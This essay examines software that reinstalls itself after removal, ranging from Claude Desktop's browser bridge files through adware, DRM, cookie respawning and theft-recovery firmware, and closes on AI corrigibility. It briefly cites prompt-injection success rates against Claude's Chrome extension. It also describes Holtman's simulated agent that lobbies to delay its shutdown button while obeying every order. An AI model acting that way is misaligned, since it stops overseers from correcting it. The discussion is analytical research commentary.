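Hanff had made a similar complaint in April about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application for its Claude models. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* concerns a set of small configuration files. Chrome and browsers built on the same code use such files to determine which program a browser extension may start. The files Hanff found allow three extensions to start a helper program inside Claude Desktop. The helper runs with the user's permissions and outside the browser's protective sandbox.

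The files do nothing unless a matching extension is installed. Once it is, Claude can open tabs, fill in forms and use websites where the user is already logged in. Hanff had installed Claude Desktop but never a Claude extension, and he says the app didn't ask him about the files or tell him about them.

He then audited a second Mac and found identical copies of the file in the settings folders for seven browsers: Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. The Chrome copy dated from December 2025 and the other six from January 2026, but Claude Desktop had rewritten all seven within about a second late on 16 April. The application's logs recorded 31 completed installations of the set. At the time, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its separate tool for programmers, listed only Chrome and Edge as supported browsers.

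Hanff concluded from the logs and the dates that Claude Desktop rewrites the files every time it starts, so that a deleted file reappears at the next launch. He does not describe testing this by deleting a file and restarting the application. The conclusion is plausible, because a program that writes all seven files without first checking for them would recreate a missing one. But he does not report how often the application had started, so the 31 installations might not correspond to 31 launches. The helper program's digital signature dates from about five hours before the last rewriting, which would also fit an installation that followed an update. If Claude Desktop rewrites the files only after updates, a deleted file would stay deleted until the next update.

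Either pattern could have an ordinary engineering purpose. The configuration file records where the helper program is, and rewriting it after a launch or an update keeps that record correct if the application has moved or changed. This would be the cruder kind of restoring code, which never checks whether anything is missing and so cannot misclassify a deletion as damage. The audit directly demonstrates repeated rewriting, which would probably bring back a deleted file. Claude Desktop is therefore a weaker precedent than Chrome, where a reporter watched a deleted file come back.

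Users on several social networks confirmed Hanff's technical finding, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026), which reported no test of its own. Pieter Arntz, who wrote the article for the security company, thought Hanff's term "spyware" was unfair because the files use a standard browser mechanism and are inactive without an extension. He still criticised Anthropic for installing them silently and giving attackers more to target.

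The security concern gives cautious users a sensible reason to delete the files and do without any connection between Claude and the browser. Malwarebytes cites Anthropic's own tests of its Chrome extension, in which attempts to manipulate Claude, for instance through instructions hidden in web pages, succeeded 23.6% of the time without countermeasures and 11.2% with them.

Such a person would also have had fewer options than a Chrome user. Hanff found no page in Claude Desktop's settings that listed the browser connections or let him revoke them. The argument that deletion is an ambiguous signal is weak here, because hardly anyone deletes an obscure configuration file from a hidden folder by accident or to free a few hundred bytes of disk space. Going by his account, the only lasting remedy is to remove Claude Desktop itself.

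Anthropic was slow to respond publicly, if it responded at all. Malwarebytes looked for a rebuttal on 22 April, found none and asked the company for comment. Hanff sent Anthropic a formal notice, which he published on That Privacy Guy, demanding an update within 72 hours that would remove the files and reinstall them only for people who had added the matching extension. He also called the installation a crime under Maltese law, again his own reading. In a later post about a complaint in Malta, Hanff wrote that the application was still writing the files at every launch after he served the notice on 21 April. The Claude Desktop release notes published between 5 and 23 June (Anthropic, 2026) list no change to the files.

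Those notes do describe a change to the application's built-in connectors, which link Claude to other services. Connectors used to stay disconnected after a crash. Since the 5 June version, existing sessions reconnect them automatically, but a connector the user deliberately disconnected stays disconnected, even after a restart. Both a crash and a deliberate disconnection leave the connector offline, so the application must now store information that distinguishes the two.

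## Why companies build software that comes back

Claude Desktop's connectors now stay disconnected because someone at Anthropic made the effort to ensure it. Other companies have had reasons not to make that effort, and a few have brought software back on purpose. Three motives recur in the documented cases: earning money from each installation, continuing to measure users, and keeping computers secure and working. Zoom wanted to save its users a click, which is a milder version of the third motive.

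### Money from each installation

An adware company earns money from a computer only while its program stays installed. Direct Revenue, founded in New York in 2002, gave away screensavers and games that also installed software to show pop-up advertisements. Advertisers paid Direct Revenue, which paid distributors to spread the software.

The New York Attorney General sued Direct Revenue in 2006 and filed the company's e-mails and accounts as exhibits. Edelman, one of the company's most persistent critics, summarises them in *People of the State of New York v. Direct Revenue, LLC*. The company's revenue rose from $6.9 million in 2003 to $39 million in 2004, when its profit margin was 66%. Each user brought in slightly more than 1.5 cents a day, so a copy of the program that stayed installed ten weeks longer earned the company about another dollar.

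Direct Revenue's staff knew that removals reduced profits. In May 2004 they took the program off the Windows list of removable programs because "insane" numbers of users were finding it there. "We are MUCH less profitable with an add/remove function in place," one employee wrote. Another expected that requiring a valid e-mail address to uninstall would sharply reduce removals, but preferred to offer no uninstaller until the law required one. The file-sharing service Morpheus, which distributed the program, had insisted on a simple uninstaller, and many of its users used it. According to MediaPost's *Documents Detail Direct Revenue Strategies*, company officer Daniel Kaufman concluded in February 2005 that where the company had a choice, the options were "no uninstall or a much more difficult uninstall".

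In one exhibit, an employee predicts that Yahoo's anti-spyware toolbar will fail to remove the program, because a helper had reinstalled it when a test computer restarted. According to another, partners may reinstall the program every day, even if the user has removed it with an anti-spyware tool, unless the disk shows that the user went through Direct Revenue's own removal website. The company therefore had a removal record, a stored note that a user had removed the software on purpose, but respected only removals made through its website. Unlike programmers who write a simple restoring loop, Direct Revenue knew that its partners would override deletions, and defended this by saying its licence allowed it.

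In 2007, the FTC similarly alleged that Direct Revenue had installed technology to secretly restore its software after consumers or their anti-spyware tools deleted it. The company's own uninstaller took ten steps, including downloading more software and turning off any third-party firewall. Direct Revenue settled for $1.5 million, about 2% of its revenue from the start of 2003 to October 2005, and agreed to provide a workable uninstaller. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz voted against the settlement because it apparently left the owners with more than $20 million.

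Judge Cahn (2008) dismissed New York's case in full in *People v Direct Revenue, LLC*, mainly because the state's investigators had clicked "Yes" to the licence in every installation they completed directly with the company, and because Direct Revenue was not liable for what independent distributors did. He also noted that users had had a way to uninstall the program since 2005, and that at most 2.4 million of 150 million claimed installations remained. He did not rule on whether the program came back after users removed it. The exhibits are therefore untested evidence selected by the company's opponent, but they are unusually direct. The company's lawyer told MediaPost that its past practices were legal and matched those of every major adware company. If he was right about the industry, the incentive affected other firms too.

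Zango, formerly called 180solutions, was a larger example. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Zango, Inc.* (2006), the FTC counted more than 70 million installations on US consumers' computers and 6.9 billion pop-ups, or roughly 100 per installation. The FTC alleged that Zango's adware silently reinstalled itself after people removed it by hand or with anti-spyware tools, in some cases under randomly generated file names. The new names are evidence of intent, because repairing a damaged program does not require renaming it. One version appeared in the Windows list of programs as "Uninstall 180search Assistant", so users hesitated to delete what looked like the uninstaller.

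Zango gave up $3 million, according to the FTC, which is about four cents per installation. InternetNews' *Zango Settles FTC Adware Charges* carried the company's statement that it had already retired the older products and that people now received a clear notice before installing its software. New York had also accused another company, Intermix, of reinstalling software that users had removed. Intermix replied that many of the disputed practices dated from earlier management, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Direct Revenue's chief executive welcomed the lawsuit against Intermix as a chance to draw a "bright line" between spyware and legitimate businesses like his own.

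Payment by installation also gave distributors a reason to keep installing a program even when their client did not want the extra copies. In one e-mail that Edelman summarises, Direct Revenue's staff complain that a distributor "tried to install us six times" and discuss how to block the repeats.

### Copy protection on music CDs

Sony BMG sold CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. It used two systems, XCP and MediaMax, from separate outside suppliers. It sold about 17 million discs with one or the other, according to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007).

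The FTC alleged that neither system came with an uninstaller or appeared in the Windows list of removable programs, and that XCP hid its files from the operating system. When people deleted XCP by hand, their CD drives stopped working. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten describe the official removal process. Users had to fill in an online form, wait a few days for an e-mail, install software and fill in a second form, then wait again for the link that removed XCP. The uninstaller worked only for a limited time and on one computer. Anyone who later got XCP again from a disc had to repeat the process.

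Most of this is obstructed removal rather than reinstatement. MediaMax came closest to reinstatement. It copied files to the computer before showing its licence and left them there if the user declined. Halderman and Felten found that if the user later inserted another disc with the newer version of MediaMax, the installer could switch the protection on permanently. This overrode the user's refusal, though the user had not removed anything. In *The State of Texas v. Sony BMG Music Entertainment, LLC*, the Texas Attorney General relied on the state's spyware law. That law has a reinstallation clause similar to California's, but the state instead cited the clauses on concealing software and misrepresenting the need for it.

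Halderman and Felten explain the incentives best. A record company could use software on its customers' computers to show them advertisements or collect information. The suppliers had a stronger reason to spread the software, because a protection system already on many computers was easier to sell to other record companies. They were also small start-ups with less reputation to lose than Sony BMG. Halderman and Felten call the strategy of spreading the software "platform building" and point out that it "takes a step backward every time a user uninstalls the software". They think this is probably why XCP's supplier did the extra work of making a separate uninstaller for each customer.

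Sony BMG lost customers' goodwill over the affair and also had to settle with federal and state authorities. In its settlement with the FTC, it admitted no violation but agreed to exchange discs, provide an uninstaller for two years and pay consumers up to $150 each for damage caused by trying to remove the software. California received $750,000 in penalties and costs and secured refunds of up to $175 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*, 2006). Another 40 states shared at least $4.25 million (New Jersey Attorney General, *Attorney General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case*, 2006).

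### Identifiers that return after deletion

Advertisers and website owners want to recognise returning visitors, usually with a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser. Someone who deletes their cookies every month can look like twelve different people in a year, which inflates the site's visitor counts and splits up the advertiser's profile of that person. Some trackers therefore recreate deleted cookies, a practice called respawning. This is not reinstatement as defined here, because a cookie is data, not software. But researchers have measured respawning across thousands of sites, and nobody has done the same for desktop programs.

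The earliest method was to keep a second copy of the identifier somewhere the user was unlikely to look. *Flash Cookies and Privacy* (Soltani and colleagues, 2009) examined 100 popular sites. More than half stored data through Flash, a browser add-on for video and games, and some used that data to restore cookies the user had deleted. In a follow-up on 100 sites, Ayenson and colleagues (2011) found two that restored deleted cookies, and one of the two also hid a copy in the browser's cache. *The Web never forgets* (Acar, Eubank and colleagues, 2014) reported an automated search that found cookies restored from Flash on 107 of 10,000 sites.

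A later method restores a deleted cookie without keeping a second copy on the computer. Fouad, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *My Cookie is a phoenix*, studied trackers that recognise a browser by its fingerprint, a combination of features such as its version, time zone and internet address. They visited 30,000 popular sites, erased everything the browser had stored, visited again and looked for cookies that came back with the same value. They discarded those that also had the same value on a second, differently configured machine, since these did not identify anyone. Then they disguised one feature at a time to see whether the cookie's value changed. On 1,150 of the sites, at least one returning cookie depended on the fingerprint.

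| Study | How the identifier survived | Sites tested | Sites with respawned cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltani and colleagues (2009) | Flash storage | 100 | Some |
| Ayenson and colleagues (2011) | Flash storage, browser cache | 100 | 2 |
| Acar and colleagues (2014) | Flash storage | 10,000 | 107 (1.1%) |
| Fouad and colleagues (2022) | Browser fingerprint | 30,000 | 1,150 (3.8%) |

The researchers looked for different techniques on different sets of sites, so these percentages do not show that respawning became more common. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, describes the 2022 figure as a lower bound and adds that trackers have since begun to recover identifiers through apps outside the browser. In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024) test for respawning much as Fouad and colleagues did. They erase the browser's data, return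 to the same sites, and then repeat the visits with a changed fingerprint.

Copying an identifier back from Flash takes code written for that purpose. Restoring a cookie from a fingerprint is weaker evidence of intent, because a tracker's server might simply calculate an identifier from the browser's features at each visit. It would then issue the same cookie again without detecting that the user had deleted the first. Fouad and colleagues show that the cookies depend on the fingerprint, but this does not establish why a given company designed them that way. They explain that trackers benefit because fingerprints change often, and a cookie lets the tracker connect the old fingerprint to the new one. The tracker then loses the user only if the cookie and the fingerprint change at once.

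*Bridging the Gap* (Smith, Torres-Agüero and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, suggests that deleting cookies may matter less in future. It examined extended identifiers, which advertising companies derive from an e-mail address or, failing that, from signals such as the internet address and device type. The share of websites sending at least one rose from 29% in January 2022 to 84% in May 2025. Of the 18 main providers, 12 sometimes reused an identifier across visits, although the data came from an automated crawler that never logged in. This reuse is not respawning, because nothing had been deleted. Some providers may also have been giving unrelated visitors the same identifier, since one identifier appeared in more than 52,000 visits and the crawler shared its internet addresses with other customers of Google's cloud service.

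### Privacy settings in Windows 10

Software companies also collect data on how their products run. Windows 10 sends Microsoft this data, called telemetry, which helps engineers find faults that no individual user would report. When a user reduces the telemetry, Microsoft's data becomes less complete.

After a major update in November 2015, some Windows 10 users complained that it had reset their privacy settings. Microsoft temporarily withdrew the update from one of its download tools and confirmed that a few preferences had not carried over for a very small number of people. It apologised and said it would restore them. It named the settings for the advertising identifier, background apps, a filter for malicious sites and syncing between devices, but not the telemetry level. Some users also reported that a telemetry service they had disabled was running again under a new name. If so, the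 service had been reinstated, whereas resetting the advertising identifier only overrode a preference.

Regulators focused on what Windows collected and how Microsoft asked for permission. In July 2016, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Microsoft to stop collecting excessive data and tracking users without their consent. It closed the case a year later, after Microsoft cut the data collected at the lowest telemetry setting by almost half. In October 2017, the Dutch authority concluded that Microsoft was breaking the law because it did not tell users clearly what it collected, so they could not validly consent. Microsoft disputed some of the Dutch findings. Neither case shows that Microsoft reset people's choices to get more data. Microsoft also fixed the 2015 fault quickly, which is some evidence that it did not.

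### Updaters that repair themselves

The security motive is the easiest to defend. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers and disrupted hospitals across England. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so computers with the update were safe from that attack and did not pass it on. A person who turns off updates can therefore put other people at risk too. EU law pushes manufacturers towards automatic security updates but lets users opt out.

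A broken updater is also hard to repair remotely, because the repair would normally arrive through the updater. Companies therefore build a second way to deliver repairs. The Chromium manual, for example, advises applications to reinstall the updater periodically. For Windows 10, Microsoft has a package, KB4023057, whose only purpose is to keep updates working. According to Microsoft's support page, the package may compress the user's files to free disk space, reset network settings and repair Windows components that are "disabled or corrupted".

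Those three words describe a decision and a fault as the same problem. A component can become corrupted by accident, but someone or something usually has to disable it. The computer's owner may do so because they are tired of restarts in the middle of the working day. Malware often turns off updates to protect itself, and a "clean-up" tool may turn them off without the user knowing what it is changing. Microsoft has a good argument for repairing the component if malware or a clean-up tool disabled it, but if the owner did, the package would presumably undo the owner's decision.

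### What a team's figures leave out

Adware firms, music companies, advertisers and the makers of updaters all benefit when more copies of the software stay installed. A team responsible for a desktop component is likely to report how many copies are active and how many updates succeed. Both figures improve when a deleted copy returns, and neither measures whether its return annoys the person who deleted it.

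An invented example shows how large the omission can be. Suppose a component has 100 million active installations, gains no new users, and loses 2 million installations in a month. Users deliberately removed 70% of these, and faults, disk cleaners and antivirus false positives account for the rest. A restoring loop brings back 80% of the missing installations, whatever the cause.

| What the software does | Active after one month | Missing copies restored | Deliberate removals undone |
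|---|---|---|---|
| Restores nothing | 98.00 million | 0% | 0 |
| Restores anything missing | 99.60 million | 80% | 1.12 million |
| Restores accidental losses only | 98.48 million | 24% | 0 |

The team can measure the first two columns of figures. It can't calculate the last one from the same data, because the loop does not record why a copy was missing. In general, if *N* is the number of installations, *r* the share that goes missing, *q* the share of those that the loop restores and *d* the share that users removed on purpose, then

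- active installations after a month = *N*(1 − *r*(1 − *q*))
- deliberate removals undone = *N* × *r* × *q* × *d*

The first formula does not include *d*, the deliberate share, so the team's report would look the same whether *d* were 5% or 95%.

Suppose an engineer on the team finds a way to tell deliberate deletions from faults and proposes restoring only the accidental losses. The month would end with 1.12 million fewer active installations, because that many people's decisions to remove the software would now stand. The apparent repair rate would fall from 80% to 24%. After a year, there would be about 83 million active installations instead of 95 million. The proposal would look like a bad idea by these measures even if nobody on the team wanted to override users' decisions.

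Real companies have other sources of information, such as complaints, support calls, users who give up the whole product, and sometimes press coverage, as with Chrome. Direct Revenue counted complaints and tracked how many people uninstalled its program, and its managers worried that too many pop-ups were driving people to remove it. But complaints arrive late and from only a few of the people affected, while managers may see the number of active installations every morning. The example illustrates a plausible pressure, but no mainstream vendor has published figures on unwanted returns, so nobody outside these companies knows how strong that pressure is.

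### The vendors' defence

Vendors can reply that most missing components went missing by accident and that people who keep a program want it to work. In the example, if users had deliberately removed only 5% of the missing copies, the loop would have made 1.52 million welcome repairs and reversed 80,000 intentional removals. Most users would be better off, and few would know anything had been wrong.

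Whether that justifies restoring everything depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If *B* is the benefit of repairing an accidental loss, *C* is the harm of overriding a deletion, and *d* is the share of losses that are deliberate, restoring everything is better than restoring nothing when (1 − *d*)*B* is greater than *dC*. If *B* and *C* are equal, more than half of the losses must be accidental. At the example's original figure of 70% deliberate removals, the benefit of a repair must be more than 2.3 times the harm of an unwanted return. That might well be true of a security updater, since a computer without one endangers others too. It would not be true of a program that shows pop-ups, because hardly anyone is worse off for losing it by accident.

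The defence is therefore strongest for updaters, but vendors who rely on it ought to know roughly what *d* is, and a restoring loop gives them no way to find out. The calculation also considers only two options, restoring everything and restoring nothing. A program that asked the user once, or kept a record of removals made through its own settings, would often avoid the mistakes of both.

Less scrupulous companies have used similar language. Direct Revenue seldom removed copies that distributors had installed without consent. It argued that doing so would "throw the baby out with the bathwater" and harm the many users who had accepted its offer (Edelman quotes the phrase from the company's answers to the state's questions). Legitimate companies had reason to worry that the same rules would apply to them. After the FTC proposed its order against Zango, a software trade association warned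 that parts of it "may unintentionally create confusion for legitimate vendors", according to a letter from the FTC (2007). Either kind of company could write code that silently reinstalls a missing program, so disguised file names and a sabotaged uninstaller are better signs of bad faith.

### Whether incentives are enough without intent

The argument from precedent depends on the claim that incentives produce software that resists removal even when nobody intends it to. Adware does not show this. If the exhibits and the FTC's allegations are accurate, Direct Revenue and Zango deliberately made removal fail because they wanted more installations.

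Sony BMG's suppliers are a mixed case. Someone deliberately designed XCP to conceal itself. MediaMax could activate itself after a user refused the licence, and Halderman and Felten suggest that its supplier either never tested what happened when someone declined and came back, or knew and did it anyway. They think it unlikely to be a coincidence that two suppliers independently adopted the methods of spyware, and suspect that both "let the lure of platform building override the risk to users". This is good evidence that the incentive was powerful, though it worked partly through deliberate choices.

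One fault in MediaMax fits the argument better. Its installer set the permissions on the program's folder so loosely that any user of the computer could replace the program with malicious code. An owner could correct the permissions, but the next time a protected disc ran, MediaMax updated itself and made the folder insecure again. The supplier gained nothing from an insecure folder. It wanted its software to be current on as many computers as possible, so it wrote code that reapplied everything at each opportunity, which also undid the owner's repair. Microsoft's loss of users' privacy settings in 2015 looks like a similar accident.

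Strong incentives do not always lead companies to build software that comes back. Google benefits from having its updater on as many machines as possible, yet Chromium's engineers test that the updater removes itself when it is no longer needed. So a team can resist these incentives if it treats failed removals like any other fault and measures them.

The evidence for the two halves of the claim comes mostly from different companies. The adware firms and, to a lesser extent, Sony BMG's suppliers show that incentives can favour software that is hard to remove, but much of their behaviour was intentional. Repair tools show that code can override a removal without that intention, but outsiders have not seen how their makers set targets or reward teams. An internal document would connect the two if it showed a mainstream vendor declining to respect deletions because its installation count would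 fall. Among the public records of these cases, only Direct Revenue's come close, and its staff were quite open with each other about wanting to stop users from leaving.

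## Whose removal counts

Direct Revenue's staff made their adware difficult to remove because doing so earned them money at users' expense. Customers pay the makers of antivirus and theft-recovery software to make it difficult to remove. These programs would be no use if malware could switch them off or a thief could delete them from a stolen laptop. On the disk, they may behave just like adware. Their makers' defence is that the right person can still remove them, which depends on who that person is and how the software can identify them.

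### Software that is meant to be hard to remove

The protective programs below let one party remove or disable them and refuse everyone else.

| Software | Who may remove or disable it | Who may not | How it tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus (Microsoft Defender) | An administrator of the computer | Other programs; users without administrator rights | An administrator account, used through one particular app |
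| Theft recovery (Absolute) | The customer who enrolled the computer | A thief, or anyone else who merely has the computer | Login to the customer's online console |
| Workplace management (Android zero-touch) | The organisation's console administrators, or the reseller | The employee | Login to the management console |
| Parental controls | The parent | The child | The parent's passcode or account |

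Malware often attacks antivirus software first. TechTarget's *Microsoft adds Tamper Protection to Microsoft Defender* gives two examples, Novter and DoubleAgent, which disabled common antivirus products. Microsoft responded with Tamper Protection, which is on by default. According to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, an administrator can still change the main antivirus settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps and users can't. The restriction to one app matters because malware often runs with the rights of whoever opened it, so checking only for administrator rights wouldn't reliably distinguish malware from an administrator.

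Tamper Protection also blocks some programs that are authorised to make changes. Kaseya sells software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers, and its *Managing tamper protection with Defender Manager* lists Defender settings that Kaseya's own tool can't manage while Tamper Protection is on. A small business may have hired the IT firm to manage those settings. Microsoft raises an alert when it detects tampering in organisations that use its security portal, so someone there may see a mistaken refusal and correct it.

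Employers go further with phones they own. Zero-touch enrolment puts a company's Android phones under its management when someone sets them up. Bayton's *Can anyone remove a device from the zero-touch console?* says employees cannot. Samsung's *Hardware Device Manager* describes a company policy on a phone's hardware components that persists through factory resets. Few people would object to this on a phone the company bought and lent out.

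Parental controls resist removal by the child who uses the device every day. This is reasonable for a seven-year-old and much less so for a seventeen-year-old, but the passcode works the same way at both ages.

### Theft recovery

A thief can wipe a laptop's disk, so theft-recovery software has to keep part of itself elsewhere, usually in the firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system starts. Absolute, the best-known supplier, has a module in the firmware of more than 600 million devices. The module is inactive until a customer installs Absolute's tracking program. From then on, it checks for the program and reinstalls it if it is missing, even if someone has wiped or replaced the disk.

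Absolute has never hidden this behaviour. The company told Paganini (2014), in *FAQ on Absolute Computrace case*, that many customers bought the product, then called Computrace, because it rebuilds itself, and that authorised customers could uninstall it whenever they liked. They do this by submitting a request in their online console, according to Dell's *How to Uninstall Absolute*. Users of Dell's computers can also disable the firmware module permanently, but only until Absolute's server activates it, after which the setting is greyed out, according to Dell's *Computrace*. After activation, therefore, only the account holder can end theft recovery, even if someone else has the computer.

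Some people using a computer with Computrace did not know there was an account. Kaspersky Lab (2014), a Russian antivirus company, investigated Computrace after finding it on its researchers' private computers, where nobody had authorised it. The company's security network detected the program running on the computers of about 150,000 users, and Kaspersky estimated that the total might exceed 2 million. It could not say how many of them knew it was there. A security blogger, bartblaze (2014), described a Lenovo ThinkPad whose firmware menu listed Computrace as "Not Activated" although it was active.

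Absolute told Paganini that it could not comment on machines it had not examined, but suggested faulty installation, improper servicing or poor IT practices as possible causes. It added that some corporate customers have the manufacturer activate the software before delivery, and that Kaspersky's own survey of new computers in shops had found no activations. Both accounts could be true. If a company activates the software and forgets to release it when selling the laptop years later, the buyer gets a tracking program that nobody meant them to have.

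Kaspersky Lab also observed that Computrace used many of the same tricks as malware, and that some antivirus products had flagged it as malicious until their makers changed their minds. An antivirus company that looked only at the program's behavior would have had good reason to block it. The case for allowing it depends on the customer's permission, which is not visible in the code.

### Lenovo Service Engine

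The Windows Platform Binary Table, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012, gives manufacturers a standard way to keep theft-recovery software on a computer. It lets the firmware give Windows a program to run at startup, as The Hacker News (2021) explains, so the program can come back after someone erases the disk and installs a clean copy of Windows. Microsoft's guidance, which the blog Grand Stream Dreams (2015) quotes, gives theft recovery as an example and acknowledges that manufacturers can use the feature to make their software "stick to the device indefinitely".

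Lenovo used Microsoft's table for a different purpose. Its consumer laptops and desktops made between October 2014 and April 2015 contained Lenovo Service Engine, which installed a program that updated drivers, firmware and preinstalled applications, according to ITPro's *Lenovo snagged in Windows 10 bloatware scandal*. The engine also sent usage data to Lenovo, which said in a statement carried by Digital Trends that none of the data identified anyone. Lenovo left the engine off its Think-branded business machines. Some of the affected computers ran Windows 7, which predates Microsoft's table, so Lenovo must have used another method on those.

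The practice became widely known in August 2015 through "ge814", a user of the Ars Technica forum. *Here's why people are furious about Lenovo laptops right now* (Chew, 2015) reported that the software reappeared even after a clean installation of Windows. Wiping the disk is the most thorough way most owners have to remove software. If an owner did this to get rid of Lenovo's programs, the programs' return meets all four conditions for reinstatement. But an owner who reinstalled Windows after a disk failure might have been glad of the drivers. *How to remove bloatware from Lenovo computers* (Consumer Reports, 2015) noted that other manufacturers had persistent installers too. It rated the drivers these installers put back "probably good", the utilities "maybe good" and the marketing software "not so good".

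As with Zoom, the practice ended more because of a security flaw than because of the reinstallation itself. An independent researcher had found the flaw that spring, and the US government warned in CISA's *Lenovo Service Engine (LSE) BIOS Vulnerability* (2015) that a remote attacker might use it to take control of a computer. Microsoft responded with new security guidelines for the table. Lenovo Service Engine did not meet them, so Lenovo removed it from the firmware of new machines, according to PCWorld. New consumer machines had the corrected firmware from June. Owners of existing machines had to install the update themselves, and Lenovo also offered a tool to delete the files and services left behind, according to its advisory, quoted in Firmware Security's *Lenovo Service Engine*.

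Microsoft's guidance forbids manufacturers from using the table to install unwanted software without adequate consent, and warns that Microsoft may delete such software with its antimalware tools. An OSNews reader pointed out that the guidance also says the "authenticated device owner should have the ability to disable or remove this functionality". Under these rules, the manufacturer can supply a program, the owner can refuse it, and Microsoft can veto it. Lenovo may not have broken any rule when it first shipped the engine. Another reader recalled that the original specification had been much weaker, and Lenovo's statement said only that the engine was inconsistent with the "new guidelines".

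Absolute's module and Lenovo's engine both used firmware to restore software to a clean disk. But Absolute's customer asks for this and can end it from the console. Lenovo's customers had simply bought a laptop, and their remedy was a tool that Lenovo published after the complaints and an update they had to know about. Purpose alone does not distinguish the two, since keeping drivers up to date is also useful. Lenovo has since sold a theft-recovery service, Smart Lock, which it activates after the customer buys it. A program restored under such a service would be much easier to defend than the 2015 engine, even if it were harder to delete.

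### Corrigible to whom

A tracking program that reinstalls itself on a stolen laptop resists removal by the thief, but the customer who enrolled the laptop can remove it through a web page. Most of the software in this section similarly follows all instructions from its vendor or registered owner and resists only other people. Whether such a program is corrigible therefore depends on who is trying to correct it.

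The 2015 definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues names the system's programmers. By that standard alone, Lenovo Service Engine did well, because it did nothing to stop Lenovo from changing or withdrawing it. The people it overrode were customers, not its programmers. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses wording that fits more cases, saying that a corrigible agent will not resist attempts by "authorized parties" to alter its goals and constraints. This can include owners and employers, but someone still has to decide who is authorised.

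Holtman's paper also shows that a corrigible agent may have to resist some people. He designs a safety layer that makes an agent accept correction, and finds that the agent then has an incentive to protect key parts of that layer. Without this protection, an intruder could remove the layer and leave an agent that no longer accepts correction from anyone. An agent that refused to let a stranger disable its off switch would be serving the people entitled to use it.

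Naming the authorised people is still not enough if the agent can influence what they decide. Holtman illustrates this with a simulated car factory. An agent without his safety layer earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people decide that petrol car production must stop, they press a button, and the agent then loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. It correctly switches to electric cars at once. Before the press, however, it can either build ten petrol cars in a time step or build nine and lobby to delay the press.

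Ten petrol cars earn the agent 20 points and ten electric cars earn it 10, so delaying the switch to electric cars by a full step gains it 10 points, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A round of lobbying loses it only the 2 points for the one petrol car it doesn't build. The agent therefore lobbies, and in the runs with the greatest lobbying power, the people never press the button during the factory's 25 steps. The agent obeys every order it receives, but it isn't corrigible, because it works to prevent the order from being given. Ordinary updaters don't lobby their owners in this way, although a vendor can get a similar result by hiding the off switch.

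### Four disputed removals

A thief has no right to decide what runs on a stolen laptop, so the return of the tracking program after he removes it doesn't meet the first condition for reinstatement. But the firmware can't detect theft. It detects only that the program is missing, so it would also restore the program if the owner wiped the disk before giving the laptop to her daughter. To prevent this, the owner has to release the laptop in the console first. That is fair to customers who enrolled their own laptops, since they know the console exists.

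When an employee uses their own phone for work, both they and their employer have a claim to it. Android Developers' *Device control* distinguishes a management app that runs as "profile owner" on a personal device from one that runs as "device owner" on a fully managed device, and the mode determines which controls the employer gets. This distinction makes sense because the company has a right to its own e-mail and documents, and the employee has a right to everything else. If the employee removes the company's software, the company may fairly cut off access to its data but not reinstall the software. A policy that survived a factory reset would be hard to justify on a phone the employee paid for. So an answer to "corrigible to whom" may also have to specify what each party has authority over.

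On a shared family computer, both parents may have administrator accounts. If one turns off the antivirus program to run a game and the other turns it back on, Tamper Protection allows both changes, as California's law would, and the parents have to settle the disagreement themselves. The situation is worse if only one adult is an administrator, because the software then treats the other adult much as it treats a child. If it also reports which pages that adult reads, it may be fully obeying an order that no administrator had a right to give about another adult.

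The hardest case is a second-hand computer that its former owner never released from the tracking program, because the wrong party still controls the software. The buyer owns the computer and wants the program gone, but the management console belongs to a company that may have forgotten the machine or gone out of business. The software can't distinguish the buyer from a thief. Kaspersky Lab called such leftovers "orphaned agents" and argued that Absolute should notify the users and explain how to deactivate the software.

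Apple faces the same problem with Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account so that a thief can't erase it and set it up again. The lock doesn't delete or restore anything, but Apple still has to decide who may remove it. A user can remove it with the account's password or the device's passcode, or submit a support request with proof of purchase, according to an archived version of Apple's *How to remove Activation Lock*. MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021) reports that the form asks for the original purchase date and place and a picture of the original receipt. Someone who bought the phone from a stranger is unlikely to have those. Apple also rejects requests for devices in Lost Mode and devices managed by a business or school, so anyone who buys a company's old phone has to persuade the company to release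 it.

### What authentication cannot settle

Making removal easier for the rightful owner tends to make it easier for an attacker too. If removal takes one click, malware may be able to imitate the click. If it takes a password, some owners will forget theirs, so the vendor needs to give them another way to remove the software, and thieves will try to use it.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a manufacturer to unlock a laptop without the password, of whom 950 are rightful owners and 50 are thieves. The manufacturer checks receipts, and 80% of the owners and 10% of the thieves pass. It unlocks 760 laptops for owners and 5 for thieves. It also refuses 235 people, of whom 190, or about 81%, own the laptop they are asking about. The manufacturer could relax the check to help these owners, but if thieves learned that it was easy to pass, stolen laptops would become more valuable and more thieves would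 probably apply.

The owner must also prove their identity to the software, and the software must verify that its instructions come from the owner's console. Kaspersky Lab reported that the protocol used by Computrace's small program in the operating system did not require the server to identify itself, so an outsider might be able to take control. Absolute replied that its communications had strong authentication and encryption and that Kaspersky had not demonstrated a successful attack. Later Dell computers activate the firmware module only after a signed exchange with Absolute's server. In 2021, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a weakness in how Windows checks the signatures on programs that firmware supplies through Microsoft's table. Even a flawless signature shows only that a program came from its stated maker, as Lenovo Service Engine did.

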